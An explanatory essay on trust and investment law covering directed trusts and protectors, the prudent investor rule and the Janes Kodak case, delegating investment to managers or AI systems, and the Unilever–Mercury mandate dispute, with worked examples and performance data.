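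Under Section 11, neither has a duty to monitor the other, or to tell Ruth that they would have acted differently. By contrast, a coagent under a power of attorney who actually knows of another agent's breach must tell the principal.

The drafters were responding to *Rollins v. Branch Banking & Trust*, in which a Virginia court held that a trustee wasn't responsible for an investment director's failure to diversify, but was liable for not warning the beneficiaries about the risk. Morley and Sitkoff object that a duty to warn could bring back the liability that section 9 removes. Their objection is fair, but the trustee may well see the danger before the beneficiary does. The bank must still send Ruth its usual reports, so she could discover the problem herself if she read and understood them.

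### Delaware and its competitors

The drafters took the wilful misconduct rule from Delaware, but Delaware law gives beneficiaries less protection than the Act does. Under Delaware's code (2020), a director is a fiduciary unless the trust document provides otherwise. In 2017 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint against a director because the document had made the role non-fiduciary. The state also defines wilful misconduct as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious, fraudulent or aimed at an unconscionable advantage, so a trustee who is merely reckless does not meet the definition.

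A Delaware trustee who carries out a director's decision must still avoid wilful misconduct. Greenleaf Trust therefore slightly overstates the gap in protection when it says that apparently neither the trustee nor the director has to owe the beneficiaries fiduciary duties. But if the director owes none, Morley and Sitkoff point out that the director who makes a decision can owe less than the trustee who carries it out.

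Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota have statutes that, read literally, free a directed trustee from all liability for following the director's instructions. Supporters argue that the settlor could have made the director the sole trustee, so the beneficiary loses nothing if a separate trustee just follows the director's orders. But the settlor chose to have a separate trustee, and may well have expected that trustee to provide some protection. Greenleaf Trust describes states adjusting these rules to attract trust business. Beneficiaries usually have no say in which state the settlor picks.

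### A risky order

Suppose the $300,000 trust that Ruth's late brother left her has a bank as trustee and Leonard as investment director. Leonard orders the bank to put $240,000 into the shares of one small mining company. The bank's trust officer thinks this is far too risky but buys the shares. They fall by 75%, and the trust loses $180,000.

In a variation on this example, the trust officer knows that Leonard is secretly selling his own shares to the trust at an inflated price, and still carries out the order. The table assumes that the trust document doesn't excuse Leonard, and that putting so much into one company was careless.

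| Law that applies | The bank only doubts the investment | The bank knows Leonard is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Leonard is liable | Leonard is liable, and probably the bank |
| Delaware | Leonard is liable, if he is a fiduciary | Leonard is liable, if he is a fiduciary; the bank only if its conduct fits the narrow definition |
| South Dakota | Leonard is liable | Leonard is liable; the bank isn't, if the court reads the statute literally |
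| The Uniform Trust Code's original rule | Leonard is liable | Leonard and the bank are liable |

The last row shows the rule the Uniform Law Commission replaced in 2018. It required a trustee to refuse an order the trustee knew would be a serious breach of the director's duty.

All four laws protect the bank in the first situation, although in an ordinary trust it would have been liable for making the same investment. Ruth's claim is against Leonard, who may not have $180,000. The model act applies the rules on trustees' bonds to directors, but a bond helps her only if the trust document or a court required one. Her brother may have chosen Leonard for his judgment without realising that Ruth would have to recover a loss like this from him instead of from the bank, which could have paid it.

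A Delaware court applied the state's rule in *Duemler v. Wilmington Trust Co.* (2004), which Magill describes. A trust's investment adviser, who was also a beneficiary, decided not to offer the trust's securities in an exchange, then sued the trustee over the loss. The court found for the trustee, which had followed the adviser's direction and hadn't committed wilful misconduct. Because the person complaining had made the decision, the case is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a beneficiary like Ruth, who had no part in it.

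### Whether a protector must act when no one asks

Robert McLean was 24 when a car accident in 1996 left him quadriplegic. He received about $1.7 million in a settlement, according to Bove's *The Trust Protector in the US*. The money went into a trust to supplement his public benefits for the rest of his life. Michael Ponder, the lawyer who had won the settlement, became the trust's protector, with the power to remove and replace trustees. The trust document made him a fiduciary but excused anything he did in good faith.

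According to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder* (2013), the original trustees resigned in 1999, and Ponder replaced them with Daniel Rau and Patrick Davis, the lawyer who had referred Robert to him. The new trustees had referred other clients to Ponder over the years, and he had shared some of the resulting fees with Davis. Robert's side alleged that Robert and his lawyer told Ponder in the summer of 2000 that the trustees were misspending the money. Davis resigned a year later. Ponder resigned at the same time, after choosing a new trustee and his own successor.

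Robert's mother, who later became a trustee, sued on the trust's behalf. No Missouri court had considered what a protector must do, so in 2009 the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide. The judge found that Ponder had "no obligation to monitor" the trustees, because the trust document didn't impose one. But he also found that a protector couldn't "simply ignore" conduct that threatened the trust's purposes, and might have a duty to remove a trustee once he knew of such conduct.

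The claim failed anyway because the trust hadn't proved that Ponder's inaction caused any particular loss. The appeals court upheld the judgment for him in 2013. According to Midpage's case summary, *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust*, Ponder relied on an expert's view that the money had gone before he had notice of the problem. A duty that begins only when someone reports a problem may begin too late to prevent much of the loss.

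Bove thinks the judge was right about the duty to act on a warning, but questions the ruling on monitoring. A fiduciary with a power has to consider from time to time whether to use it, and it is hard to see how Ponder could have done so without looking at what the trustees were spending. Midpage's summary lists Bove among the experts whose evidence the judge excluded in the case, but his argument is still good, especially for a beneficiary as dependent on others as Robert. However, a duty to monitor would turn an occasional favour into a continuing job, and fewer friends would agree to do it. Bove advises settlors who want monitoring to put it in the document.

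The model act wouldn't have settled Robert's case, because it doesn't cover a power to remove trustees. Other state law governs that power and can impose weaker duties. In Texas, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2025* (2025), a protector whose only power is to appoint and remove trustees and other office-holders may not be a fiduciary.

### Gaps in responsibility

The main criticism of divided trusts is that each person can blame someone else. The bank can say it was following orders, Leonard can say he relied on the bank's figures, and Daniel can say he didn't know anything was wrong.

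Morley and Sitkoff reply that the model act increases the total duties owed to a beneficiary. The director has all the duties a trustee would have had, and the trustee must also avoid wilful misconduct. Magill, who observed the drafting committee as an executive of the trust company Northern Trust, quotes an early aim of the project, which was that there should always be a decision maker who owes the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty.

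Whenever someone uses a power that the act covers, Ruth can identify who owed her a duty. The act protects her much less well against mistakes that nobody notices, because it doesn't require anyone to watch the person in charge. A protector's office can also fall vacant. In the Bermuda trusts, the veto disappeared whenever there was no protector. The act instead applies the rules for a vacant trusteeship, unless the trust document provides otherwise.

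### Whether the protector is independent

A protector may also be too close to the trustee, as Ponder's shared fees suggest, or too loyal to the settlor. Briggs and Richards cite a Jersey case in which beneficiaries asked a court to remove a protector who saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". The court called this a misconception, because his main duty was to the beneficiaries.

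The usual defence is that settlors choose protectors because they know them, and that a stranger might be more independent but would understand less about the family. Protectors who are fiduciaries also owe a duty of loyalty. Both points have some merit, but someone has to enforce that duty, and Ponder paid nothing after nine years of litigation. Settlors could reduce the risk by choosing someone who knows the family but has no business with the trustee.

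States also differ on which companies can be directors. Michigan requires an organisation to have state permission to exercise trust powers, while New Hampshire, South Dakota and Tennessee allow an ordinary company to serve. A provider could perhaps become the investment director of Ruth's trust in one of those three states and let its AI agent choose the investments. The bank would then have to carry out the agent's instructions and would have little responsibility for whether they made sense. If Ruth wanted Daniel to watch the agent, the trust document should require him to review its decisions at set times and give him the right to see its records. Using a second AI agent from the same provider would be cheaper, but it might share the first agent's faults, and the provider would have little reason to make it check the first agent's decisions strictly.

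## The prudent investor rule: from permitted lists to a standard of conduct

In a directed trust, the settlor decides who picks the investments. In most other trusts, the trustee picks them, and the law determines how much freedom the trustee has. For a long time, many trustees had to follow a list of approved investments, much as Ruth might give an AI agent a list of approved funds. American states have since replaced the lists with a standard called the prudent investor rule.

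### Lists and the prudent man

After the South Sea Bubble, a London share mania, burst in 1720, the English Court of Chancery settled on a list of investments it would presume proper for trustees. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) describes how legislatures in England and the United States later wrote similar lists into statutes. The lists tended to favour government bonds and first mortgages and to leave out company shares.

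A list of permitted investments, like other rules set in advance, is easy to apply. But it controls the trustee by taking away powers, including some that would help the beneficiary.

In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected this approach. It held that trustees must "observe how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their ..." when investing for the long term, and weigh the probable income against the probable safety of the capital. Lawyers call this the prudent man rule. Most states adopted it only in the mid-twentieth century, after the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute.

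The switch changed less than it seemed to, because courts turned decisions about particular trusts into general rules about types of investment. By 1959 the Restatement (Second) of Trusts presumed it improper to buy shares in a company without regular earnings and dividends, while government bonds were ordinarily acceptable. Judges worried much more about borrowers failing to repay than about inflation. If prices rise by 7% a year, a fixed income from bonds buys about half as much after ten years.

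Courts also judged each investment separately, often with hindsight. In 1931 a New Jersey judge wrote that in August 1929 it had been "common knowledge" that a stock market crash "was almost sure to occur". He thought the executors should have sold their shares at once, and that their pay should reflect the loss.

### How a risky asset can make a portfolio safer

Suppose a trust holds $100,000 in the shares of an airline, which does well when oil is cheap. The trustee considers moving $20,000 into a small oil company, whose shares are far more volatile. The oil price is equally likely to rise or fall next year.

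| Portfolio | Return if oil falls | Return if oil rises | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline only | +12% | −4% | 4% | 8 points |
| Oil company only | −20% | +30% | 5% | 25 points |
| 80% airline, 20% oil company | +5.6% | +2.8% | 4.2% | 1.4 points |

The standard deviation measures how far returns spread around their average. With two equally likely outcomes, it is half the gap between them. The mixed portfolio has a higher average return than the airline alone and much less risk, and it makes money in both outcomes. Yet a list that banned small oil companies would have left the trustee with only the airline shares. And if oil fell, a court that looked at each investment separately might order the trustee to repay the $4,000 lost on the oil shares, even though the whole portfolio gained $5,600 that year.

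Real shares rarely move in such exact opposition. In general, if a fraction *w* of the money goes into the oil company, the variance of the portfolio (its standard deviation squared) is

(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*

where *a* and *b* are the standard deviations of the airline and the oil company, and *r* is the correlation between them. The correlation is −1 if they always move in opposite directions, as in the table, and 1 if they move in step. A small enough holding in the oil company lowers the total risk whenever *r* is less than *a*/*b*, which here is 8/25, or 0.32. If the two are uncorrelated, putting 10% into the oil company reduces the standard deviation from 8 points to 7.6. If they move in step, it rises to 9.7.

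Whether an oil company's stock is too risky for a trust depends on what else the trust owns. A permitted list allows or bars the stock regardless of whether the trust owns shares in an airline or already owns shares in five oil companies.

### What the 1994 act requires

The *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (1994) is a model state law based on this theory. By 2006 every state had adopted it or a similar statute. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill to adopt the model there, includes the drafters' comments with the text.

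Under the act, a court must judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. No type of investment is improper in itself. The trustee needs an overall strategy whose risk and return suit the trust, and must consider factors such as inflation, tax, the need for cash and the beneficiaries' other resources. The drafters' comments contrast a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means with one that builds up money for "a young scion of great wealth". The widow's trust can tolerate less risk, because the trustee may have to sell shares after a crash to pay her bills.

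The trustee must also diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to, such as a family business that the settlor wanted to keep or a heavy tax bill on selling. Investors can usually expect a higher return for bearing the risk of the market as a whole, but, as the comments put it, "nobody pays the investor for owning too few stocks". During the 1973 oil embargo, shares in international oil companies fell while shares in domestic oil and coal producers rose, so an investor who owned both offset some of the losses.

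Courts must judge a trustee's decision by the facts at the time, not by the result, so a careful choice that loses money is not a breach. But a trustee who invests most of Ruth's money in one company because of a tip has probably breached the rule even if the shares double, though there would be no loss to repay.

The prudent investor rule is a default, so a settlor can still write a list of permitted investments into the trust. Without such a list, a trustee can't be certain in advance that a portfolio will meet the standard. Extreme caution no longer guarantees protection from liability, since beneficiaries can also sue a trustee for taking too little risk.

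### The bank that kept the Kodak shares

The best-known case on diversification is the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Estate of Janes* (1997). Rodney Janes, a former state senator, died in May 1973 and left about $3.5 million, including $2.5 million in shares. Kodak made up about 71% of the shares and half of the estate. Most of the money was to go into trusts to support his widow, Cynthia, for life and to benefit charities. A bank was her coexecutor and the only trustee.

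On 9 August 1973 a bank officer proposed selling 800 Kodak shares to raise cash for taxes and fees, and keeping the rest. Kodak was trading at about $139. Cynthia Janes, who was 72 and had no business experience, met the bank's staff that September and agreed to sell about 1,200 shares. The staff told her they would keep the others but didn't discuss what she needed to know to judge that plan. They never discussed investments with her again and never contacted the charities.

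By March 1978 the price had fallen more than 70%, to about $40. The bank kept most of the shares until 1986 and 1987.

The bank argued that New York law didn't penalise a failure to diversify unless there was a further "element of hazard", such as weak finances or bad management. Kodak had none of these and was popular with professional investors. The court refused to limit the duty to a checklist or to treat every failure to diversify as a breach, so the outcome depended on what the bank had done. According to Casebriefs, the court faulted the bank for failing to analyse the estate formally or make an investment plan to suit its purposes. The bank had also ignored its internal protocol, which advised special caution.

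The trial judge set the surcharge at $6,080,269, which is what the Kodak money would have become in the bank's own diversified fund. The New York Appellate Division, in *Will of Janes, Matter of* (1996), held that the bank owed the lost capital but not the lost profits, and cut the surcharge to $4,065,029. The Court of Appeals agreed. Much of the $4,065,029 must be interest, because the shares the bank should have sold were worth about $1.69 million in 1973.

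The courts held that the bank should have sold by 9 August 1973, barely five weeks after it took office and just before the price collapsed. The bank wrote its proposal to hold the shares that day and did not mention the risk of having so much in one company, which makes the date easier to defend, although it looks like hindsight. In *Janes*, the courts applied New York's older prudent person rule, so a court could insist on diversification even before the 1994 act.

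Other banks have had mixed results in court over Kodak shares. The New York Appellate Division's *In re Hunter* (2012) concerned a surcharge of more than $4.3 million on JPMorgan Chase for keeping a concentration of the shares. But New York Appellate Digest's *Trustee Was Not Negligent In Its Management of Three Trusts* describes how an appeal court cleared the trustee of three trusts that began with Kodak shares, because the objectors hadn't proved that it failed to diversify within a reasonable time.

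### A diary without reasons

A court that judges a trustee's conduct as of the time of the decision needs evidence of what the trustee was thinking then. In the New York Appellate Division's *In the Matter of the James M. McDonald III Trust* (2026), a bank had sold 93% of a trust's J.C. Penney shares by October 1983, about ten years after the trust received them. The bank relied on a handwritten "investment diary" of purchases and sales. The diary recorded an "Initial Review" in 1973 and "Reviewed for losses" in 1982, but gave no details of either.

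The bank's expert said the industry doesn't expect detailed records of such decisions. The court still refused to dismiss the beneficiary's claim without a trial. The diary was consistent with both careful management and a standard ten-year plan that nobody had adapted to this family.

### What trustees did with the new freedom

States adopted the prudent investor rule in different years, mostly in the 1990s, so researchers can compare trustees in states that had adopted it with trustees in states that hadn't yet. *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2007) makes this comparison with data for 1986 to 1997. It finds that institutional trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their assets in shares after their state adopted the rule.

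Some critics, especially after the 2008 crash, thought this showed that trustees were taking too much risk. They wanted the law to return to lists or to "safe harbours", investments that would protect a trustee from liability.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's 2017 study therefore examined which trusts bought the extra shares. It used banks' reports to a federal regulator from 1986 to 2008, with the average size of a bank's trusts as a rough measure of how much risk those trusts could bear. Shareholdings rose by 3.34 points overall. Among banks with mid-sized trusts, the effect was about 4 points, and it grew from around 1 point in the year of the change to about 6 after five years. The quarter of banks with the smallest trusts, which averaged less than roughly $165,000, showed no clear change. The drafters had hoped for this pattern when they decided not to exempt small trusts.

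The study also looked for rebalancing, which means restoring the planned mix after prices move. If a trust starts with $50,000 each in shares and bonds, and the shares rise by half, they are worth $75,000. To rebalance, the trustee sells $12,500 of shares and buys bonds. The banks reported their holdings only at the end of each year, so the evidence is indirect. After the reform, changes in trusts' shareholdings followed the market's January-to-September returns more closely, but not its full-year returns. This pattern is consistent with trustees selling some shares partway through rising years. They don't seem to have bought more in falling years, perhaps because they needed cash for beneficiaries.

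These findings weaken the claim that banks bought shares without regard to risk, but they don't show that the trusts ended up with the right amount of risk, a limitation stated in the study. The data also can't show whether trustees diversified better, and bank averages could hide a portfolio like the Janes estate's. The data exclude trusts run by relatives or family lawyers, who may have no investment policy statement and no bank examiner to ask for one. The case for a safe harbour, such as a broad index fund, seems stronger for those trustees than for banks.

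### Delegation with care

A trustee who knows little about investing may do best to hire someone who does, but under the 1959 Restatement, a trustee couldn't properly give another person the power to select investments. Section 9 of the 1994 act reversed that rule, so trustees no longer need express permission to delegate, though an agent under a power of attorney usually does.

The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the manager, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the manager's work. A trustee who does all three isn't liable for the manager's decisions. The manager owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and, by accepting the job, submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

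If a carefully chosen manager loses the money, the loss therefore falls on the beneficiary unless the manager breached that duty and can pay. This is hard on a beneficiary who chose neither the trustee nor the manager. Because recovery depends on the manager's liability, the terms of the delegation also matter. According to the drafters' comments, a trustee couldn't prudently accept a clause that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement.

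### Whether the manager can be an AI system

*AI adoption widespread amongst professional trustees* (Marchant, 2026) reports that professional trustees in the UK pensions industry already use AI for a wide range of functions. Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that section 9 probably lets an American trustee go further and delegate investment decisions to an AI system. The act doesn't define "agent", and Palkowski found no statute that excludes software. Courts reviewing a delegation look at how carefully the trustee chose and supervised the agent, and pay little attention to what kind of agent it was.

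The rest of section 9 makes this reading difficult. Software can't owe a duty of care or submit to a court. If it counted as the agent, a careful trustee wouldn't be liable for its decisions, and the beneficiary would have no claim against the software either. *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026) describes a wider gap in accountability, as AI spreads while trust law weakens. Palkowski himself concludes that the AI system works as a "delegated tool" under the trustee's continuing responsibility. But a trustee who uses a tool hasn't delegated to anyone, and so shouldn't get section 9's protection.

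Treating the provider as the agent makes more sense. The provider can accept the appointment, owe the duty and pay damages. If it refuses and only licenses the software, the trustee should remain liable for every trade. English law may also need to change. Brown, a legal scholar at Swansea University, thinks that trustees' existing investment duties already help them manage the risks of generative AI, but recommends targeted legislation and guidance.

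Suppose a trustee wants a provider's AI agent to invest the $300,000 that Ruth's brother left her. On Palkowski's account, choosing the agent prudently would include checking its past results, data, methods, risk controls and conflicts of interest. He accepts that this is harder when nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions. Past results may also be a weaker guide than a human manager's, because an update can change how the system behaves overnight. The trustee should at least find out which version produced them, and whether the provider profits from the funds the agent picks.

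The terms could limit any one company to 5% of the portfolio and require $20,000 to be kept in cash for Ruth's expenses. They should allow only the trustee to change the objective. A custodian could enforce the 5% limit by rejecting trades that break it. The trustee should also reject a standard licence that excludes the provider's liability for reckless mistakes, even if the alternative costs more.

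Section 9 requires periodic review but sets no interval. A yearly meeting may be enough for a manager who trades a few times a month, but an AI agent could rebuild the whole portfolio many times between meetings. Palkowski would have trustees review software updates and unusual results as well as performance. For Ruth's trust, that could mean sending an automatic alert whenever the share of risky assets leaves an agreed range, and testing each new version on past market data before it is used. The provider would also need to keep the old versions and the data they used, because a court may have to judge in 2036 whether a trade in 2027 was prudent at the time.

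## Unilever and Mercury: what a written investment mandate can and cannot secure

A 5% limit on any one company, or a cash reserve for Ruth's expenses, would normally go into an investment policy statement, which the client and the discretionary manager agree on, usually as part of their contract. Some of its terms are limits that the manager must obey. Others describe a result that both sides hope for, and a client who mistakes such a term for a binding one may have no claim if the result isn't achieved. In 2001, Unilever's pension fund and its former manager disputed a term of this kind in a London court.

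### The parts of a policy statement

Suppose Ruth gives a firm $200,000 to manage. Her statement might contain these terms:

| Part | Ruth's version | Does it bind the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Pay Ruth $8,000 a year and keep up with inflation | No, it guides the firm's choices |
| Benchmark | 60% a world share index, 40% a government bond index | No, it is a yardstick for results |
| Permitted assets | Listed shares, government bonds and cash | Yes |
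| Limits | At most 5% in one company; no borrowing | Yes |
| Risk tolerance | Not expected to trail the benchmark by more than 3% in a year | Depends on the wording |
| Reporting | Holdings and returns every quarter | Yes |
| Review | A meeting each year, and whenever Ruth's needs change | Yes, but only to hold the meeting |
| Termination | Ruth can leave at 30 days' notice | Yes |

The binding terms mostly concern things the firm controls, such as how much of a company it buys, rather than what the shares return. Even a simple limit needs careful drafting. If a 4.8% holding rises in price until it makes up 6% of the portfolio, the firm has broken the limit without buying anything, so the statement should give it a deadline for selling the excess.

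A firm that promised to match the benchmark would owe Ruth any shortfall, whatever the cause. Firms rarely promise this because it amounts to a guarantee, according to Mondaq's *The Unilever/MAM Case*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith. According to the briefing, Paul Myners's 2001 review of British institutional investment recommended that pension trustees and managers agree in writing on an objective, a benchmark, risk limits and the manager's approach. It also recommended that they fix a period for judging results, during which the trustees wouldn't dismiss the manager for poor returns alone.

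### Unilever's two numbers

Mercury Asset Management had managed money for the Unilever Superannuation Fund since 1987. Mercury's original objective was to "maximise long-term returns" at the level of risk normal for a balanced fund. Mark Tapley, who advised Unilever in the case, calls this a "managers know best" approach in the pensions magazine IPE.

Under a new agreement that took effect at the start of 1997, Mercury was to aim to beat a benchmark by 1% a year, measured over at least three years. According to Mondaq, the agreement also set a downside tolerance: unless conditions were unusual, Mercury was not expected to trail the benchmark by more than 3% over any four quarters in a row. Mercury also agreed to use the highest standards of care and expertise.

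The portfolio was worth about £1 billion, of which £600 million was in British shares run by Alistair Lennard. He held shares in only 43 to 63 companies at a time, with over 75% of the money in 20 of them. He invested far more than the benchmark in general industrial companies and less in every other sector, above all financial companies. Industrial shares then performed worst and financial shares best. According to Euromoney's *Fund management*, Mercury replaced Lennard in mid-1997, but the results got worse. Unilever ended the contract in March 1998 and later sued for £130 million, by which time Merrill Lynch owned Mercury.

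PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) gives the returns for both periods, which show what happened to each £100 in the fund:

| | Benchmark | Mercury | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1997 | £100.00 | £100.00 | None |
| End of 1997 | £117.80 (up 17.8%) | £109.90 (up 9.9%) | £7.90 |
| End of March 1998 | £130.99 (up another 11.2%) | £120.67 (up another 9.8%) | £10.32 |

Unilever put the total shortfall at 10.5%, and rounding in the published returns can explain the small difference. Mercury had made the fund more than £200 million, but matching the benchmark would have made over £300 million.

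In 1997 alone, £100 would have grown to £118.80 at 1% above the benchmark and to £114.80 at 3% below it. Mercury finished £4.90 below the lower figure. If the tolerance had been a guarantee, Unilever could have claimed at least that £4.90 without proving that anyone had been careless.

### A promise or an aim

Unilever argued that the 3% was an instruction about how much risk to take, and that a competent manager following it would have built a less extreme portfolio. It did not claim that Mercury had guaranteed the 3%. Jonathan Sumption, Unilever's barrister, said that the portfolio's performance was "sensitive to an extreme degree" to whether Lennard's judgments about the market were correct. Unilever accepted that a manager can be wrong about industrial companies, but objected to how much Lennard had bet on being right.

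Much of the argument was about how often a careful manager may miss a tolerance. Klein (2001) reports in *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit* that Unilever said Mercury should have been 95% certain of staying within the 3% tolerance, which allows a miss in one year out of 20. Mercury's head of risk control, Peter Stanyer, said the firm had followed the industry standard, which allowed a miss in one year out of six.

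Managers control this chance through tracking error, the standard deviation of the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's. According to Tapley, Unilever's side thought the mandate called for a tracking error near 2%, while Mercury began with 3.5% or more. If the yearly gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance of trailing by more than 3% is

Φ((−3 − *m*)/*s*)

where *m* is the average amount by which the manager expects to beat the benchmark, *s* is the tracking error, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number.

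| Tracking error | Chance of a miss if the manager beats the benchmark by 1% on average | Chance if the manager only matches it on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 3.5% | 12.7% | 19.6% |

Mercury had assumed in its calculations that its managers would beat the benchmark by 1% a year. Stanyer conceded that without this assumption the chance of a miss was 50% higher, about the difference in the table's second row. A firm that assumes its own skill will therefore underestimate the risk to its client.

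Mercury also measured risk by calendar year, though the contract referred to any four successive quarters. A five-year period contains 17 runs of four quarters but only five calendar years, so a fund has many more chances to miss. Tapley compares this to a driver who has budgeted for speeding fines, then finds four times as many cameras on the road and has to slow down or pay more.

Another weakness was how the industry converted monthly tracking error into a yearly figure. The usual method multiplies the monthly figure by the square root of 12, so 1% a month becomes about 3.5% a year. This is correct only if a bad month does not make another bad month more likely. A fund that trails its benchmark by 1% every month is about 12% behind after a year. Mercury's fund trailed its benchmark for eight quarters in a row.

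If a portfolio has a tracking error of 3.5% and no expected outperformance, a shortfall as large as Mercury's in 1997 should happen about once in 80 years. Such a rare result supports Unilever's claim that the real risk was higher than Mercury thought, but doesn't prove it, because among hundreds of pension portfolios, a few will have a once-in-80-years shortfall every year by bad luck alone.

### What the client knew

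Merrill argued in its defence that nobody had treated the 3% as binding, and that Unilever knew how Mercury invested. The minutes of the pension trustees' meetings didn't mention a downside tolerance. Hugh Stirk, a former trustee, admitted that the contract was unclear on the point. The judge, Mr Justice Colman, called the concept of a target under the agreement "a pretty nebulous one", as reported in Klein's *Judge Says Unilever Targets "Nebulous"*.

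Unilever hadn't watched the portfolio closely either. Stirk said the trustees knew that Mercury held few companies but not how risky this was. Wendy Mayall, the fund's chief investment officer, said she had only "cast her eye over" an important performance report. She also told the court that it was "extremely dangerous territory" for a client to start doing the manager's job, according to IPE. That is a reason to leave the choice of shares to the manager, but she could still have read the report carefully. Anyone who saw that 20 companies made up three-quarters of the portfolio could have asked how that fitted with a 3% tolerance.

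Supervision at Mercury was no better. According to Just Food, Lennard's former boss, John Richards, agreed in court that the only controls on a manager were colleagues who might talk them out of an idea. A limit of, say, 5% on any one holding would have given both sides something definite to check.

### The settlement and what it left open

The parties settled in December 2001, after 28 days in court. The Irish Times' *Unilever, Merrill Lynch settle High Court case* quotes their statement that Merrill would pay "without admission of liability". Press reports put the sum at up to £70 million, or about £7 for every £100 in the original portfolio. In Euromoney's *A lot of money to get nowhere*, Dugald Eadie, who was due to give expert evidence for Unilever, guesses that the case cost £10 million. He thinks Mercury had failed to keep up with what investment management now meant, but that there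 had been no fraud or incompetence.

Because there was no judgment, the court didn't decide whether Mercury was negligent, whether a downside tolerance binds a manager, or whether a client who barely reads the reports should recover less. Merrill may have settled because it thought it would lose, or because it wanted to end weeks of bad publicity. The size of the payment suggests that Merrill took the claim seriously, but either motive could explain it.

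Few similar claims succeeded afterwards. In *Suing fund managers*, a note from the following years, the law firm CMS identified only one other recovery, a settlement with the Sainsbury's pension fund, and no reported decision that had found a fund manager negligent. The note suggests that a court would compare such a case to one over a surveyor's faulty valuation. The client would have to show that the return fell outside the range a competent manager could have produced, and that carelessness had caused this. That would require detailed records of what the manager did and why, and enough money at stake to justify paying people to study them. Ruth's $200,000 wouldn't be enough. If her portfolio trailed its benchmark by the same 10.32 percentage points, she would be about $20,600 short, and a lawsuit could easily cost that much.

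### How a target changes what the manager does

A measured target can also lead a manager to protect her results against the benchmark at the client's expense. Suppose banks make up 20% of the benchmark and she thinks they are badly overpriced. If she holds none and banks do 30 percentage points better than everything else, her fund trails the benchmark by 6 points and she may lose the client. If she holds 15%, it trails by only 1.5. Holding 15% is safer for her job but leaves the client with shares she expects to fall. When they do fall, the benchmark falls too, so her results still look fine by comparison.

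A manager who stays close to the index is also expensive. If 90% of a portfolio matches the index and the fee is 0.8%, the client is paying 8% on the remaining 10%, where the manager uses any judgment, since an index fund could have supplied the rest for very little.

A manager who has already fallen behind is tempted to do the opposite and gamble. Suppose he is 5 points behind in September, and the client will dismiss him if he is more than 3 behind at the end of the year. If he invests cautiously, he will almost certainly lose the account. A gamble with an equal chance of gaining 3 points or losing 5 gives him an even chance of keeping it, but on average it loses the client a point.

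Judging results over a longer period, as Myners recommended, weakens both temptations but also keeps a bad manager in place for longer. A limit on tracking error restricts the gamble but doesn't stop a manager from copying the index. An AI agent has no job to protect, but a provider that tunes its agent to score well against a benchmark over a year could unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

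### How delegated portfolios perform

Trailing a benchmark is ordinary. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, compare professionally managed accounts with S&P and other indexes over the ten years to December 2025:

| Share of US-managed accounts that trailed their benchmark | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, institutional accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Shares, separately managed accounts for smaller investors | 80% | 95% |
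| Bonds, institutional accounts | 42% | 50% |
| Bonds, separately managed accounts for smaller investors | 57% | 95% |

Ruth would be in the second or fourth row. Courts have good reason to ask for proof of carelessness, because if trailing the benchmark alone were a breach of duty, four in five institutional share managers would have committed one.

Managers report these figures themselves, and firms with poor results have less reason to submit them, so the true picture is probably worse. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025, but six months is too short a period to say much about skill. S&P has an interest in the comparison because it earns money from indexes, but a separate study found a similar pattern. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained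 ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that only 5% of active funds in large US growth companies survived for ten years and beat their passive benchmark.

### Whether clients can pick better managers

A client's main sanction is to dismiss the manager and hire another. Unilever replaced Mercury with JP Morgan, but dropped that firm too after two years of poor results, as Just Food's *Poor pension fund performance under Unilever's second fund manager* reports.

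Unilever's experience was fairly typical. Goyal and Wahal's *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008) studied 3,400 pension funds and similar institutions in the United States from 1994 to 2003. These institutions hired managers who had recently done much better than their benchmarks, but the advantage disappeared afterwards. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* summarises an earlier draft of the study, in which managers of US shares beat their benchmarks by a total of 12% in the three years before being hired and by 0.7% in the three years after.

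Goyal and Wahal also compared the managers whom clients dismissed with those who replaced them. If the clients had kept the old managers, their returns would have been no different, and they would have saved the cost of moving the money, perhaps 1% to 2%. Dismissing managers therefore seems not to have raised returns on average. But clients still need the power to dismiss a dishonest manager, and the threat of dismissal may keep others careful.

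Past results are a poor guide partly because they contain much luck. In Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues' *Persistence Scorecard*, only 4.5% of funds investing in large US companies that started in the top half stayed there for five years. If a coin toss had decided each year's ranking, about 6% would have stayed.

Clients also favour people they know. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, examined 5,245 hiring decisions by US institutions between 2002 and 2017. They compared each manager hired with the others who offered the same kind of investment at the time. Any one manager in these groups had about a 1% chance of being hired, and a personal connection to the client raised that chance by 18%. The connected managers didn't earn higher returns or charge lower fees after they were hired.

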